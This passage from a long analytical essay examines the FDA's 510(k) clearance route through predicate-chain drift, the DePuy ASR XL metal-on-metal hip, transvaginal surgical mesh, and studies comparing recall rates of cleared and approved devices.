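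De Novo improved predicate chains, because a chain that starts with a De Novo device starts with a product whose own risks and benefits FDA has weighed. That is not true of most chains that start before 1976. Companies were slow to use De Novo, however, and by May 2014 it had produced only 47 new device types, according to Shapiro.

### How far a chain can drift

Suppose a new device can be up to 5% worse than its predicate on some measure of performance and still pass, and each new device becomes the predicate for the next. If every device loses the full 5%, performance after two steps is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90% of the original, and after *n* steps it is 0.95 to the power *n*. After ten steps it is about 60% of the original, although no reviewer has accepted a loss of more than 5%.

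This is a worst case. It assumes that one number can sum up performance, that every company uses the whole 5%, and that every change makes the device worse. It also assumes that each device is compared only with the one just before it. If the average loss is 1%, ten steps leave about 90% of the original performance. If five steps each lose 5% and five each gain 5%, the last device is only about 1% worse than the first.

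The 5% figure is also invented. The law sets no such tolerance and requires the new device to be as safe and effective as its predicate. Some slack exists in practice because tests are imperfect. If a test cannot distinguish 95 from 100, a device at 95 will pass. The slack may be far below 5% for properties that a laboratory can measure precisely, such as the strength of a metal rod, but it is probably larger for harms that appear only after years in the body.

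Ten steps also take a long time. Shapiro sampled 200 clearances from 2013 and 2014 and found that the median predicate was 53 months old. At that pace a chain that began in 1976 would have reached its tenth step around 2020. Some chains move much faster, since the youngest predicate in the sample was one month old.

Drug researchers call a similar problem "biocreep." In a non-inferiority trial, they test whether a new drug is worse than an existing one by no more than a preset margin. If a slightly worse drug passes and becomes the comparison for the next trial, and this happens several times, the last drug may be little better than a placebo. Researchers can guard against this by always comparing new drugs with the best established treatment, and by setting the margin at a fraction of that treatment's proven advantage over a placebo.

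The 510(k) route lacks both safeguards. The company chooses the predicate, and the law sets no general margin. In many chains, nobody rigorously tested the first device, so even if we knew that the latest device performed 60% as well as the first, we would not know how well it worked.

Defenders reply that devices can also improve from one clearance to the next. Since 1990 the law has plainly allowed a device that is better than its predicate to count as equivalent. The House committee expected the standard to "evolve slowly as the prevailing level on the market changes." Shapiro adds that companies have a reason to choose recent predicates, because a bigger difference between the new device and its predicate means more testing. Older predicates can also be legitimate choices, for instance when a company wants to sell poor or rural hospitals a cheaper manual version of an automated device.

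This is a good answer to the claim that chains must get worse, and competition probably does push quality up for many products. But the law permits improvement without requiring it, and competition works best on qualities buyers can see. A surgeon can tell immediately whether an implant is easier to insert, but may need ten years to learn that it fails more often.

Devices in a chain can also drift away from the original without any loss of measured performance. One company changes the material, the next changes the shape, and a third changes how the device attaches to the body. Each change may raise only familiar questions when the reviewer compares the device with the one before it. Yet the last device may have so little in common with the first that decades of experience with the first are almost no help in judging it. Products also change between filings, because companies largely decide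 whether a modification is big enough to need a new 510(k), as the Institute of Medicine's *The 510(k) Clearance Process* (2011) points out.

Finding out how much real chains have drifted would require tracing them. The Institute of Medicine found that FDA could not do this in 2011 because its data systems did not adequately link each clearance to its predicates.

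## Metal-on-metal hips

A total hip replacement has a stem that fits inside the thighbone, a ball on top of the stem, and a cup fixed in the pelvis. In many designs the ball turns against a plastic lining in the cup, but in a metal-on-metal hip a metal ball turns directly against a metal cup. In 1987 FDA put these hips in Class III, which normally requires premarket approval. To sell the ASR XL in the United States, however, DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, only had to show that the hip was substantially equivalent to earlier ones. FDA cleared it in July 2008 without a clinical study, and DePuy recalled it two years later.

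### The Class III backlog

The ASR XL could take the 510(k) route because metal-on-metal hips were among the old Class III device types for which FDA had not yet called for approval applications. According to FDA's *515 Program Initiative*, there were more than 170 such types at the start, and FDA meant their use of the 510(k) route to be temporary. O'Reilly reports that only ten of 1,200 Class III devices came under intense scrutiny between 1976 and 1990. He seems to be counting products while FDA counts types, but on either count FDA had made little progress by 1990.

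The 1990 Act told FDA to set a schedule, and in 1994 FDA ranked the remaining types by priority. GAO's *Medical Devices* (2009) found that FDA had still not finished the work. From fiscal 2003 to 2007, FDA had cleared devices of 24 Class III types through 510(k). It had since moved four of these types to Class II, which left 20 Class III types that could still be cleared through 510(k). FDA officials told GAO that they were committed to dealing with these types but gave no date.

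Over those five years FDA cleared 228 Class III submissions through 510(k) and approved 170 original PMAs. Comparing these counts somewhat overstates the role of the lighter 510(k) route for high-risk devices, because companies also use 510(k)s for changes to existing products, while the PMA count leaves out the 664 supplements FDA approved for changes to approved devices. FDA was also tougher on Class III 510(k)s, clearing 67% of them against 90% for the lower classes.

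In late 2009 FDA began a program to settle the 26 device types still on its own list. For each one it had to collect the evidence, consult a panel, publish a proposal, consider comments and issue a decision. Congress simplified the last step in 2012 by letting FDA issue an order instead of a regulation. FDA still missed its mid-2015 target. According to GAO, it finished in December 2019, 43 years after the Medical Device Amendments.

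According to FDA's *515 Project Status*, the agency kept ten of the 26 device types in Class III and required premarket approval for them, moved ten to a lower class, and divided six between classes depending on their use or technology. Much of the backlog therefore did not need premarket approval, and requiring it for every type in 1990 would have wasted a lot of effort. But FDA could only find out which types needed it by reviewing them, and it kept postponing those reviews.

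### A type that FDA would neither call in nor downgrade

Plastic linings in hip implants wear, and the debris can destroy the surrounding bone. *The 10-year outcomes of the ASR XL Acetabular System*, a study from a Chinese hospital, explains that a metal cup was expected to wear less and left room for a larger ball, which is harder to dislocate. Surgeons therefore favored metal-on-metal hips for younger and more active patients, who would also have them the longest.

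In 1982 an advisory panel thought a performance standard would make metal-on-metal hips safe enough for Class II, but FDA disagreed and chose Class III. In January 1989 FDA announced that it intended to require approval applications, and in 1994 it gave these hips high priority, but it did not call for the applications.

In 2000 the Orthopedic Surgical Manufacturers Association petitioned FDA to move the hips down to Class II. The panel voted five to two against the change. FDA's *Orthopedic Devices; Denial of Request for Change in Classification* (2002) gives the reasons. Researchers had not followed enough patients for long enough. The metal particles were much smaller than the debris from other hips, and nobody knew what they did in the body. Laboratories had mostly tested wear under ideal conditions, but FDA wanted tests at extreme angles, under heavier loads, and with repeated stopping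 and starting.

FDA added that it might call for approval applications later, but it did not formally propose doing so until January 2013. The panel may have encouraged the delay. According to a headline in The Gray Sheet's trade report *Metal Hip Class II Status Not Supported By Existing Data* (2002), the panel called the applications a low priority.

FDA rejected the manufacturers' petition, concluding that no one knew how to make this type of hip reasonably safe with Class II controls, but it kept clearing new versions. This was legally consistent because the petition concerned the safety of the whole type, while a 510(k) required FDA to judge only whether a new hip resembled an old one.

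Money alone probably does not explain this delay. When FDA proposed to require premarket approval (PMA) applications for metal-on-metal hips, it expected seven. The Congressional Research Service cites a GAO estimate that FDA spent an average of $870,000 reviewing each PMA in 2005, so reviewing seven would have cost about $6 million. FDA also had other device types to deal with, but it had already made this one a priority.

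### Ninety-five ancestors

*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) uses FDA records to trace the origins of the ASR XL hip implant back more than five decades. It identifies 95 devices in the chain, including 52 cups or cup components and 15 balls and sleeves. The reviewers who cleared the ASR XL did not have to trace this chain.

The last few steps are easier to follow. The table uses FDA records republished by the firm Innolitics, including its pages on the first ASR cup and the ASR 300.

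| New device | Cleared | Predicates |
|---|---|---|
| ASR cup | August 2005 | DePuy's Pinnacle metal-on-metal cups, Wright Medical's Transcend hip, DePuy's Ultima unipolar head and sleeves |
| ASR 300 cup | January 2008 | ASR cup, Pinnacle cup, Porocoat Lunceford cup |
| ASR XL cup | July 2008 | ASR cup, ASR 300 cup, ASR sleeve adapter, Transcend hip in larger sizes, Ultima head and sleeves, two stems |

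Three of the ASR XL's seven predicates were thus other ASR products, and FDA had cleared one of them only five months earlier.

The chain went back to three metal-on-metal hips from before 1976, the McKee-Farrar, the Ring and the Sivash. RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013), a professional society's account of the article by Ardaugh and colleagues, quotes their finding that all three had gone out of use long before 2008 because surgeons had to replace them much more often than other hips.

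The original hips were bad, so drift from a good original was not the main problem. A manufacturer could reasonably answer that modern metal-on-metal hips are better made than those of the 1960s, and that the failure of an earlier hip does not mean later ones will fail. But if a new hip is safe because it differs from the McKee-Farrar, its equivalence to the McKee-Farrar is not evidence that it is safe.

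### Splitting and combining predicates

FDA found the ASR XL equivalent because its surface, metal-on-metal joint and ball size each resembled a feature of an earlier device. But according to RAPS, no earlier device had combined all three. Ardaugh and colleagues called this a "split predicate."

FDA used that term only for filings that mix one device's intended use with another's technology. The Institute of Medicine distinguishes this from using multiple predicates, where a company combines the functions of several devices. The ASR XL mostly fits the multiple-predicate description because nearly all its predicates were parts of total hips. The Ultima head is a doubtful case because a unipolar head is normally for a partial replacement, in which the ball turns against the patient's own socket. Its record in that use doesn't show how it wears against metal.

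A new combination of parts needs its own test because wear depends on how the parts work together. Suppose one hip has a large ball and a plastic lining, and seldom dislocates. Another has a small metal ball in a metal cup, and wears slowly. Neither record shows how a large metal ball will wear in a metal cup. For the same swing of the leg, the surface of a 46 mm ball slides about 1.6 times as far as that of a 28 mm ball. The angle of the cup also affects wear, because a steep cup can concentrate the load on its rim.

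These interactions mattered. FDA's proposed order in the Federal Register (2013) describes British research in which metal-on-metal hips with larger balls failed more often, although men with these hips needed slightly fewer repeat operations for dislocation. British regulators also identified the angle of the cup as a risk factor, which was close to the condition FDA had asked manufacturers to test in 2002.

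Laboratory tests might still have missed the fault, because the tests behind an equivalence finding were not sound for these hips. FDA acknowledged in 2013 that existing tests could underestimate wear in metal-on-metal hips by a factor of ten, and that researchers had no agreed way to test what happens when the ball and cup separate slightly.

FDA had some warning about long lists of predicates. An internal analysis, described by the Institute of Medicine, found more adverse-event reports on average for devices whose filings cited more than five. Complicated devices may both cite more predicates and go wrong more often, so this doesn't prove that combining predicates causes harm. FDA proposed to restrict or end split predicates, and industry groups objected that this could discourage innovation.

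The single-predicate rule in FDA's 2014 guidance would probably not have stopped the ASR XL in 2008, because DePuy could have named the similar ASR cup of 2005 as its predicate. The rule would have had more effect in 2005, when a reviewer would have had to compare the first ASR cup with one older hip and treat every departure from that hip as a difference.

### The warnings from abroad

National registries in Australia and Britain record each hip replacement and any later revision, which is surgery to replace some or all of the implant. In September 2008, two months after FDA cleared the ASR XL, the Australian registry reported that the hip had a high revision rate. DePuy withdrew it from Australia in 2009, citing "declining demand". In 2010 the registry for England and Wales reported that about 13% of ASR XL hips had needed revision within five years, more than four times the rate for all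 hip replacements. DePuy began a worldwide recall that August. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall DePuy ASR XL Acetabular Cup System* (2011) puts the recall in the middle of the agency's three categories of seriousness.

Metal-on-metal hips performed poorly as a group, and the ASR was especially bad. By 2010 the Australian registry had found that 6.3% of metal-on-metal hips needed revision within seven years, compared with 3.7% to 4.2% for the other common combinations of materials. Citeline's *Metal-On-Metal Hips Get Failing Grade In New Registry Analysis* describes an analysis of more than 400,000 implants in which metal-on-metal hips had a notably higher five-year revision rate even with the ASR excluded.

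The main concern was that the metal ball, as it rubs against the cup, sheds fine particles and releases cobalt and chromium into the blood. The particles can inflame and damage the tissue around the joint and produce noncancerous masses called pseudotumors. In the Chinese study, patients with ASR hips had higher levels of both metals than patients with comparable devices. In UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013), Redberg warned that repeated operations could leave some people needing walkers or wheelchairs, and that some could die.

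One Finnish hospital implanted 1,036 ASR hips in 887 patients between 2004 and 2009. By September 2016 it had done revision surgery on 316 of these patients, or 36%, according to *Host-specific factors affect the pathogenesis of adverse reaction to metal debris*. Closer monitoring accounts for some of these operations. Among the patients studied in detail, surgeons often operated because metal levels in the blood kept rising.

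About 93,000 people worldwide had received an ASR hip. In November 2013 Johnson & Johnson agreed to pay roughly $2.5 billion to settle some 8,000 American lawsuits. The Congressional Research Service estimated that 500,000 Americans had a metal-on-metal hip of any make.

FDA's clearance of the hip through 510(k) spared DePuy a clinical trial, but it was also part of the reason the patients could sue. In *Lohr*, the Supreme Court allowed claims over the design of a cleared device. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it held that federal law blocks many such claims once FDA has approved a device through PMA.

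Because DePuy had started the recall itself, the ASR XL remained a valid predicate, and in principle another company could have cited it for several more years.

### Would a trial have caught it?

Ardaugh and colleagues thought a clinical trial might have revealed the fault, because the Australian registry showed a high revision rate after nine months. But a registry covers far more patients than a premarket trial, and whether a trial would have found the fault depends on its size and length.

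Suppose that the true five-year revision rates were 13% for the ASR XL and 3% for an ordinary hip, and that revisions came at a steady pace. A trial would need about 110 patients with each hip to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference after five years, at the usual 5% significance level. Few companies would want to wait that long. After two years the rates would be about 5.2% and 1.2%, and the trial would need about 300 patients in each group. With 150 in each, researchers could expect about eight revisions with the ASR XL and two with the ordinary hip, and would have only about an even chance of a statistically significant result.

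This is optimistic, because the ASR's revision rate got worse with time. If only 3% of the ASR hips had needed revision within two years, the trial would have needed about 1,000 patients in each group. A two-year trial of several hundred people might well have caught the ASR XL, but it could also have missed it, and it would almost certainly have missed the smaller problem with metal-on-metal hips in general. To detect the difference between 6.3% and 4.2%, researchers would have had to follow about 1,800 patients in each group for seven years.

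Measuring metal in the blood could have given an earlier warning. But FDA would have had difficulty refusing approval on that basis, since as late as 2016 it thought there was too little evidence to link particular metal levels to particular outcomes. PMA also does not guarantee a good trial. The Congressional Research Service describes a study of approvals for high-risk heart devices between 2000 and 2007, which found that only 27% of the approvals rested on a randomized trial.

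Premarket approval might have helped more by bringing in evidence from patients abroad. An applicant must submit full reports of all clinical investigations of the device, including foreign ones. By July 2008 surgeons abroad had been implanting ASR hips for at least four years. FDA could have delayed approval until it had an analysis of those patients, and the delay would have done little harm to anyone who could choose an ordinary hip instead.

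### The order of 2016

In May 2011 FDA ordered the makers of metal-on-metal hips to study patients who already had them, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* (2012). FDA did not propose calling for approval applications until January 2013, and it issued the final order on 18 February 2016.

FDA's *Effective Date of Requirement for Premarket Approval* (2016) required companies to apply for premarket approval of their metal-on-metal total hips by 18 May 2016 or stop selling them. The deadline came almost forty years after the Medical Device Amendments became law. The order did not cover hip resurfacing devices, which cap the top of the thighbone instead of replacing it and which FDA regulates separately. No metal-on-metal total hip received approval in the years that followed, and the devices disappeared from the American market.

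## Surgical mesh

Unlike metal-on-metal hips, surgical mesh was in Class II, where FDA had put it in 1988, so 510(k) was its normal route. Problems arose when companies sold mesh, which was known mainly from hernia surgery, for a different operation in another part of the body.

Mesh is a sheet or strip, usually of synthetic fiber, that surgeons implant to support weak tissue. In a hernia, an organ pushes through a weak spot in the abdominal wall. In pelvic organ prolapse, the bladder, womb or bowel sags against the walls of the vagina. Surgeons can repair a prolapse by stitching the patient's own tissue (native tissue repair) or by inserting mesh through the abdomen or the vagina. They also treat stress urinary incontinence, in which coughing or exercise makes urine leak, by placing a strip of mesh called a sling under the urethra.

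### From hernias to the vagina

Surgeons had reason to want something better than stitches for prolapse. Between 6% and 29% of women needed another operation after a repair, according to *The Role of Vaginal Mesh Procedures in Pelvic Organ Prolapse Surgery*. Mesh made from polypropylene, a plastic, had worked well for hernias, and surgeons came to see prolapse as another kind of hernia, as *The international discussion and the new regulations concerning transvaginal mesh implants* explains. The success of polypropylene slings encouraged them further.

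The comparison with hernias had limits. Mesh behind the vaginal wall can wear through it, which doctors call exposure, or pass into the bladder or rectum. Scarring and shrinkage around the mesh can make sex painful. The surgeon also guides needles by touch, without a full view.

The forces on the mesh differ too, and FDA did not design its tests around them. In 1999 FDA asked companies for a mesh's tensile and burst strength, but not for its behavior under repeated loading, according to *Recent advances in pelvic floor repair*. Researchers then knew little about the mechanics of the pelvic floor. A company could show that its mesh was as strong as a hernia mesh, but no one knew how strong or flexible a vaginal mesh ought to be.

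### How a new operation counted as the same use

A new device must share its predicate's intended use, but it may have different "indications for use", meaning the conditions and patients it is for. If the intended use of mesh is to support weak tissue, repairing a hernia and repairing a prolapse are two indications within one use. FDA began clearing mesh for prolapse on this basis in 1992, under its general regulation for surgical mesh, and eventually cleared more than 100 such filings, according to its order in the Federal Register (2016).

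Defining some uses broadly makes sense. The Institute of Medicine points out that sutures, clamps and similar tools serve in many operations, and that requiring evidence for every disease and body part would be an unreasonable burden. Broad definitions cause difficulty when a general tool evolves into a product for one purpose. The first mesh designed for prolapse reached the market in 2001, and companies later sold kits with needles and anchors for placing the mesh. These products could still cite a general-purpose mesh as their predicate.

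FDA rarely objected to new indications. Just over 12% of the Class II and III filings it reviewed between 2005 and 2007 had a different indication from the predicate, and in over 99% of those cases FDA decided that the intended use had not changed.

The FDA could have decided otherwise for vaginal mesh, as it had for the spinal catheter in its 1986 guidance. Exposure of the mesh through the vaginal wall was arguably a new risk comparable to spinal cord injury. Mesh may have seemed more familiar because surgeons had used it in abdominal prolapse repairs since the 1970s, but that was a different operation.

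### The ProteGen sling

Surgeons had used Ethicon's Mersilene, a polyester mesh, to treat hernias since 1954. Boston Scientific used it as the predicate for ProteGen, a sling for incontinence that FDA cleared on 15 November 1996. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* (Zargar and Carr, 2018) reports that the filing's public summary mentions laboratory tests without details and contains no clinical evidence.

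Surgeons were already making slings from Mersilene by 1973, and early results showed 126 of 136 women cured after an average of 30 months, according to *Biomaterials in urinary incontinence and treatment of their complications*. *Recent advances in pelvic floor repair* therefore goes too far in describing Mersilene as untested in the pelvic floor. The early results support the idea of a Mersilene sling, but they are weaker evidence for ProteGen and do not cover the larger pieces of mesh that surgeons later placed through the vagina to repair prolapse.

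Boston Scientific recalled ProteGen about three years after its clearance, according to Drugwatch's *Transvaginal Mesh Recalls & Discontinued Products*. Complications had been increasing, such as erosion through the vaginal wall. By then FDA had cleared several other products based on ProteGen, including the In-Sling in 1997 and Ethicon's tension-free vaginal tape (TVT) in 1998. Zargar and Carr trace 103 later devices to ProteGen's clearance, directly or through intermediate products.

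The chain continued with TVT Secur, a sling that Ethicon introduced in 2006. It needed only one incision and had new tips to hold it in place. Ethicon relied on evidence about the original TVT and on animal tests of how firmly the tips held, according to *Single incision device (TVT Secur) versus retropubic tension-free vaginal tape device (TVT)*.

ProteGen remained a valid predicate after the recall. Barring it in 1999 would have made little difference, because TVT and the other early descendants had their own clearances and could serve as predicates instead.

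### Sixty-one devices and no trials

In *Trials of transvaginal mesh devices for pelvic organ prolapse*, Heneghan, Goldacre and colleagues (2017) searched FDA's records for devices that descended from ProteGen or from a 1985 clearance of Mersilene. They found 61, including slings and prolapse mesh, and no clinical trial evidence in the filings for any of them.

The researchers started from two ancestors and worked forward, so their count does not show what share of all mesh came from those two. They also had to rely on public documents, which are often incomplete. In a second check that depends less on FDA's files, they compared the clearance dates of mesh products tested in 37 randomized trials of prolapse surgery with the dates of the trials. For the 29 products they could trace, the first trial always appeared after clearance, with a median delay of five years and a maximum of 14.

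The shortest delay, one year, was for Ethicon's Prolift. But Ethicon's parent, Johnson & Johnson, had started selling Prolift in 2005, three years before FDA cleared it, so surgeons had been implanting it for about four years when the trial appeared.

Heneghan's team argues that the design changes should have ruled out equivalence, according to the University of Oxford's *Regulation of implanted devices needs to recognise the higher potential risk*. The changes probably would have done so under the House committee's narrow reading in 1976, but a mesh with a new weave or a new way of anchoring could still pass FDA's looser test.

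### What the comparison left out

The best evidence on harm came from studies published after the products were on sale. FDA's 2014 proposal to move prolapse mesh to Class III, *Reclassification of Surgical Mesh for Transvaginal Pelvic Organ Prolapse Repair* (Federal Register), cited a review of 110 studies covering 11,785 women. About 10.3% had mesh exposure within a year of surgery. With permanent synthetic mesh, 56% of exposures required removal in an operating room. At those rates, 10,000 women with synthetic mesh would have about 1,030 exposures and need about 580 operations, and some women would need two or three.

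In a second review, the rate of repeat surgery for complications was 7.2% after vaginal mesh and 1.9% after native tissue repair, although researchers had followed the mesh patients for only 17 months, compared with 32 months for the others.

Mesh often restored the anatomy, especially at the front wall of the vagina, but women who had it reported no greater improvement in quality of life than women whose surgeons used only stitches. A 510(k) review could easily miss this because it compared a new mesh with an earlier one, its predicate. Even if the two matched perfectly, a patient deciding on surgery still needed to know whether any mesh was better than none.

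### From the first warning to the end of sales

FDA issued its first public warning about vaginal mesh in October 2008, after receiving more than 1,000 reports of problems with products from nine manufacturers. It called the complications rare. In July 2011 FDA announced that serious complications were "not rare" and that mesh might expose patients to greater risk without working better. Medical Xpress (2011) reported that FDA scientists acknowledged the earlier description was mistaken.

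That September, an advisory panel recommended Class III for vaginal prolapse mesh. A working group of four manufacturers and the trade association AdvaMed argued that it should stay in Class II, according to NAFC's *FDA Statements Regarding Transvaginal Surgical Mesh*.

In January 2012 FDA began ordering companies to study products they were already selling. Of 119 orders that Heneghan and colleagues examined, 79 ended because the company had taken the device off the market and 26 because it had dropped the use in question from the label. Only 11 orders led to studies. There were seven studies in total, and none had reported results by March 2017. The orders therefore did more to protect future patients than to inform women who already had the implants.

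FDA proposed the move to Class III in 2014 and completed it in January 2016. FDA's *Obstetrical and Gynecological Devices* (2016) explains that Class II controls could not provide reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, and that without an established benefit the risks were potentially unreasonable. FDA declined to ban or recall the mesh because it thought some women with severe or recurrent prolapse might benefit. Carome (2019), health research director of the consumer group Public Citizen, told a later panel that the group had petitioned for a ban in 2011, arguing that mesh offered no meaningful benefit over other repairs.

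Even after the 2016 order, the 1976 law's grace period for old devices let companies keep selling prolapse mesh for 30 months before they had to apply for premarket approval. FDA classed all surgical mesh as a preamendments device, so a prolapse mesh cleared in 2010 got the same grace period as one sold before the law.

Three products remained in April 2019, two from Boston Scientific and one from Coloplast. FDA rejected the companies' applications and ordered them to stop selling the products. Jeffrey Shuren, who ran FDA's device center, said the agency had needed evidence that mesh "worked better than surgery without the use of mesh", according to Mesh Medical Device News Desk. Boston Scientific had told the panel that the benefits of its products outweighed the risks, RAPS reported.

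| Step | Date | Years since ProteGen's recall | Years since first FDA warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| First warning | October 2008 | about 9 | 0 |
| Complications "not rare" | July 2011 | about 12 | 2.7 |
| First study orders | January 2012 | about 13 | 3.2 |
| Proposal for Class III | May 2014 | about 15 | 5.5 |
| Move to Class III | January 2016 | about 17 | 7.2 |
| Deadline for PMA applications | July 2018 | about 19 | 9.7 |
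| Order to stop sales | April 2019 | about 20 | 10.5 |

Counting from 2008 is fairer to FDA because ProteGen treated a different condition. But the ProteGen recall, which came before most of the prolapse products existed, was a warning that mesh could erode through the vaginal wall.

No one knows exactly how many injuries the delay caused. FDA received 19,043 adverse event reports about prolapse mesh from 2011 to 2013, but such reports do not show how often injuries occur, and publicity can increase their number. More than 100,000 lawsuits were under way by late 2017, according to *Transvaginal mesh failure* (Heneghan, Aronson and colleagues, 2017), but these included suits over slings.

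The companies' final study results, in 2021 and 2022, were better than the earlier evidence suggested. According to FDA, the Boston Scientific and Coloplast products were about as safe and effective as native tissue repair after three years. FDA kept to its decision because mesh added the risks of exposure and erosion without a better outcome. That judgment is reasonable for most patients, but it is less clearly right for women whose earlier repairs have failed. FDA had thought mesh might benefit these women, and they now have no approved vaginal mesh.

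### Moving one type at a time

Existing law thus let FDA move a device from clearance to approval. But FDA had to show that this type of device needed the change, convene a panel, publish proposals and answer about 200 comments on the new classification alone. Much of the evidence came from women who already had the implant. By Zargar and Carr's count, FDA moved two of 37 groups of surgical mesh to approval. It did not change the general rule that had allowed a broad intended use to cover a new operation.

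A related problem arises when a company leaves the riskier use off the label. FDA cleared small stents for bile ducts, mostly in patients with advanced cancer, for whom long-term durability mattered little. The Institute of Medicine cites an estimate that up to 90% of the stents' use was in blood vessels, a use that would have required premarket approval.

Slings for incontinence, mesh placed through the abdomen for prolapse, and hernia mesh are all still cleared through 510(k). The evidence for full-length slings is fairly strong. The 2011 panel had clinical trials to review, and FDA reported success in about 70% to 80% of women after a year, similar to surgery without mesh. About 2% had erosion in that time, compared with roughly 10% for vaginal prolapse mesh. Having ProteGen as a predicate did not make TVT a bad product, but the evidence that slings work came from later trials rather than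 the comparison with ProteGen.

The panel was less confident about mini-slings, a shorter type of sling, and FDA ordered studies of them while leaving them in Class II. In 2024, FDA concluded from the completed studies and 30 randomized trials that mini-slings performed about as well as full-length slings. The company studies cover only products whose makers completed them, so they do not show how every mini-sling ever sold performed.

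The argument for abdominal mesh is that the risk depends on whether surgeons insert the mesh through the abdomen or the vagina. In one trial, 3 of 53 women needed more surgery within two years of an abdominal repair with mesh, compared with 12 of 55 after a vaginal repair with mesh. The trial was small, but larger reviews also found fewer operations for complications after abdominal repair.

FDA did not weigh the evidence on hernia mesh in the 2016 order. About 50 commenters had asked it to reclassify other kinds of mesh, and it replied that those were outside the scope of the proceeding.

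## What recall studies show

Metal-on-metal hips and vaginal mesh are well known because they failed, so they cannot show how often FDA clears a bad device. To find out whether clearance by comparison lets through worse devices in general, researchers have mostly studied recalls.

In a recall, a company corrects or removes a device that breaks FDA's rules, usually because the device is faulty or may endanger health. FDA sorts recalls into three classes. Class I is the most serious, although Class I devices are the ones with the lowest risk. In a Class I recall, the product has a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death. In a Class II recall, the likely harm is temporary or reversible, or the chance of serious harm is remote. In a Class III recall, harm is unlikely.

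A recall does not mean that most units are faulty. In *Public Health Effectiveness of the FDA 510(k) Clearance Process*, an analysis for the Institute of Medicine, Maisel (2011) notes that companies sometimes recall a product when the chance of a malfunction or injury is below 1%.

### Counts and rates

*Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process* (Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen, 2011), the best-known recall study, examined 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 that FDA thought could involve serious health problems or death. Eighty of the devices (71%) had come through 510(k), 21 (19%) through premarket approval (PMA), and eight were exempt from review. The researchers concluded that the process needed reform.

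These counts are misleading without rates. About 98% of the products FDA clears or approves in a year come through 510(k), so most recalls would probably involve cleared devices even if both routes were equally safe. GAO reported about 12,100 clearances and 170 original approvals in fiscal years 2003 to 2007. Dividing the recalls by these numbers gives roughly 0.7 serious recalls per 100 clearances and 12 per 100 original approvals. Counting the 664 approved supplements as products lowers the PMA figure to 2.5, which is still higher than the 510(k) figure. The years do not quite match, and many of the recalled products were older, so these rates show only the rough size of the difference.

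The study's counts do not support the claim that cleared devices cause a disproportionate share of the most serious recalls, which Shapiro objects to the study as purporting to show. But Class III devices were overrepresented among the cleared devices with serious recalls. According to the review *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States and the European Union?*, 13 of these 80 devices were in Class III. That is 16%, while Class III devices made up only about 2% of clearances. Some of this excess would be expected from high-risk products on any route, but Congress had meant these products to go through PMA.

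Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021) compared the two routes in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration*. They looked for recalls of every device that FDA cleared or originally approved from 2008 to 2017, following each one from the day it reached the market to the end of 2019.

| | 510(k) | PMA |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 28,246 | 310 |
| Had any recall | 10.7% | 27.1% |
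| Had a Class I recall | 0.8% | 5.2% |
| Estimated chance of any recall within nine years | 12.6% | 32.0% |
| Estimated chance of a Class I recall within nine years | 0.9% | 5.8% |

After allowing for time on the market, approved devices had 2.7 times the risk of a recall and 7.3 times the risk of a Class I recall compared with cleared devices. The researchers had set out to test the hypothesis that cleared devices had the higher risk.

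Approved devices are high-risk by definition, and FDA more often requires studies of them after approval, so their recall rate does not show that PMA makes devices more dangerous. The comparison also depends on how the researchers counted devices. Dubin and colleagues counted a new 510(k) for a changed device as another device, but did not count supplements to a PMA. If a change made through a supplement leads to a recall, FDA lists the recall under the original approval.

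This could explain the whole difference. Earlier research found medians of between 6.5 and 50 supplements per approved device. If each approval covered about seven products that would otherwise have needed their own 510(k)s, and only one product in each recalled group was at fault, the two routes would have about the same rate of Class I recalls. An earlier team found that cleared devices were twice as likely as approved ones to have a serious recall, and Dubin and colleagues think that team counted supplements as devices. But some supplements only change a label, so counting all of them makes the recall rate for approved devices look too low.

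A closer look at PMA devices also reveals little about which ones will fail. Mooghali and colleagues examined 193 high-risk devices that FDA approved between 2014 and 2023. Most features of the devices, their trials and their reviews had no significant association with later recalls, according to RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls*.

### What a recall measures

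Recalls often have little to do with FDA's comparison of a new device with its predicate. Maisel found that manufacturing errors caused 28.8% of recalls of cleared devices and design problems 28.4%. Another 16.3% came from faulty materials or components, 11.9% from changes in, for example, specifications or suppliers, and 7.1% from employee mistakes. The comparison might reveal a bad design or an unsuitable material, but not that a factory will later package the product badly.

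Manufacturing recalls may still be evidence against the 510(k) route, though not against the idea of comparing new devices with existing ones. A 510(k) review normally does not include the factory inspection that comes with a PMA. If inspections prevent some manufacturing errors, Congress could add inspections to the 510(k) route and keep substantial equivalence.

Recalls also miss a good deal of harm. Maisel counted 2,361 reports to FDA of deaths involving devices cleared from 1996 to 2009, and 70% of the reports concerned devices with no recall. Such reports are incomplete and don't prove that a device caused the death. But some products with serious safety problems have left the market without a formal recall, including Essure, a permanent contraceptive implant. The class of a recall can also mislead. Dubin and colleagues judged that a surgical stapler with a Class I recall did much less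 damage to public health than the ASR XL hip, which FDA cleared the same year and which had a Class II recall.

Recall rates vary widely by type of device. In their data, 16.1% of radiology devices had a recall but only 2.6% of physical medicine devices did, although nearly all had passed the same legal test. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices*, which covers clearances from 2008 to 2023, gives a rate of 6.2% for plastic surgery devices and 11.4% for all others. Within plastic surgery, the rate ranged from 4.1% for lasers and similar equipment to 14.6% for implants and fixation devices, of which there were only 41.

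### Devices based on recalled devices

FDA assigns devices to the two routes by risk, which makes the routes hard to compare. Two teams avoided this difficulty by studying only cleared devices and asking whether problems with a predicate predict problems with the devices that cite it.

In *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, Kadakia and colleagues (2023) examined 156 cleared devices that had Class I recalls between 2017 and 2021. They identified predicates for 127 of these devices, and 56 of the 127 (44%) had a predicate that had also had a Class I recall. Of the original 156 devices, 104 had served as predicates for a total of 265 newer devices. For 50 of those 104, at least one of the newer devices had a Class I recall. Devices whose predicates had Class I recalls were 6.4 times as likely to have one themselves as devices in a matched comparison group (95% confidence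 interval, 3.6 to 11.4), so chance is an unlikely explanation.

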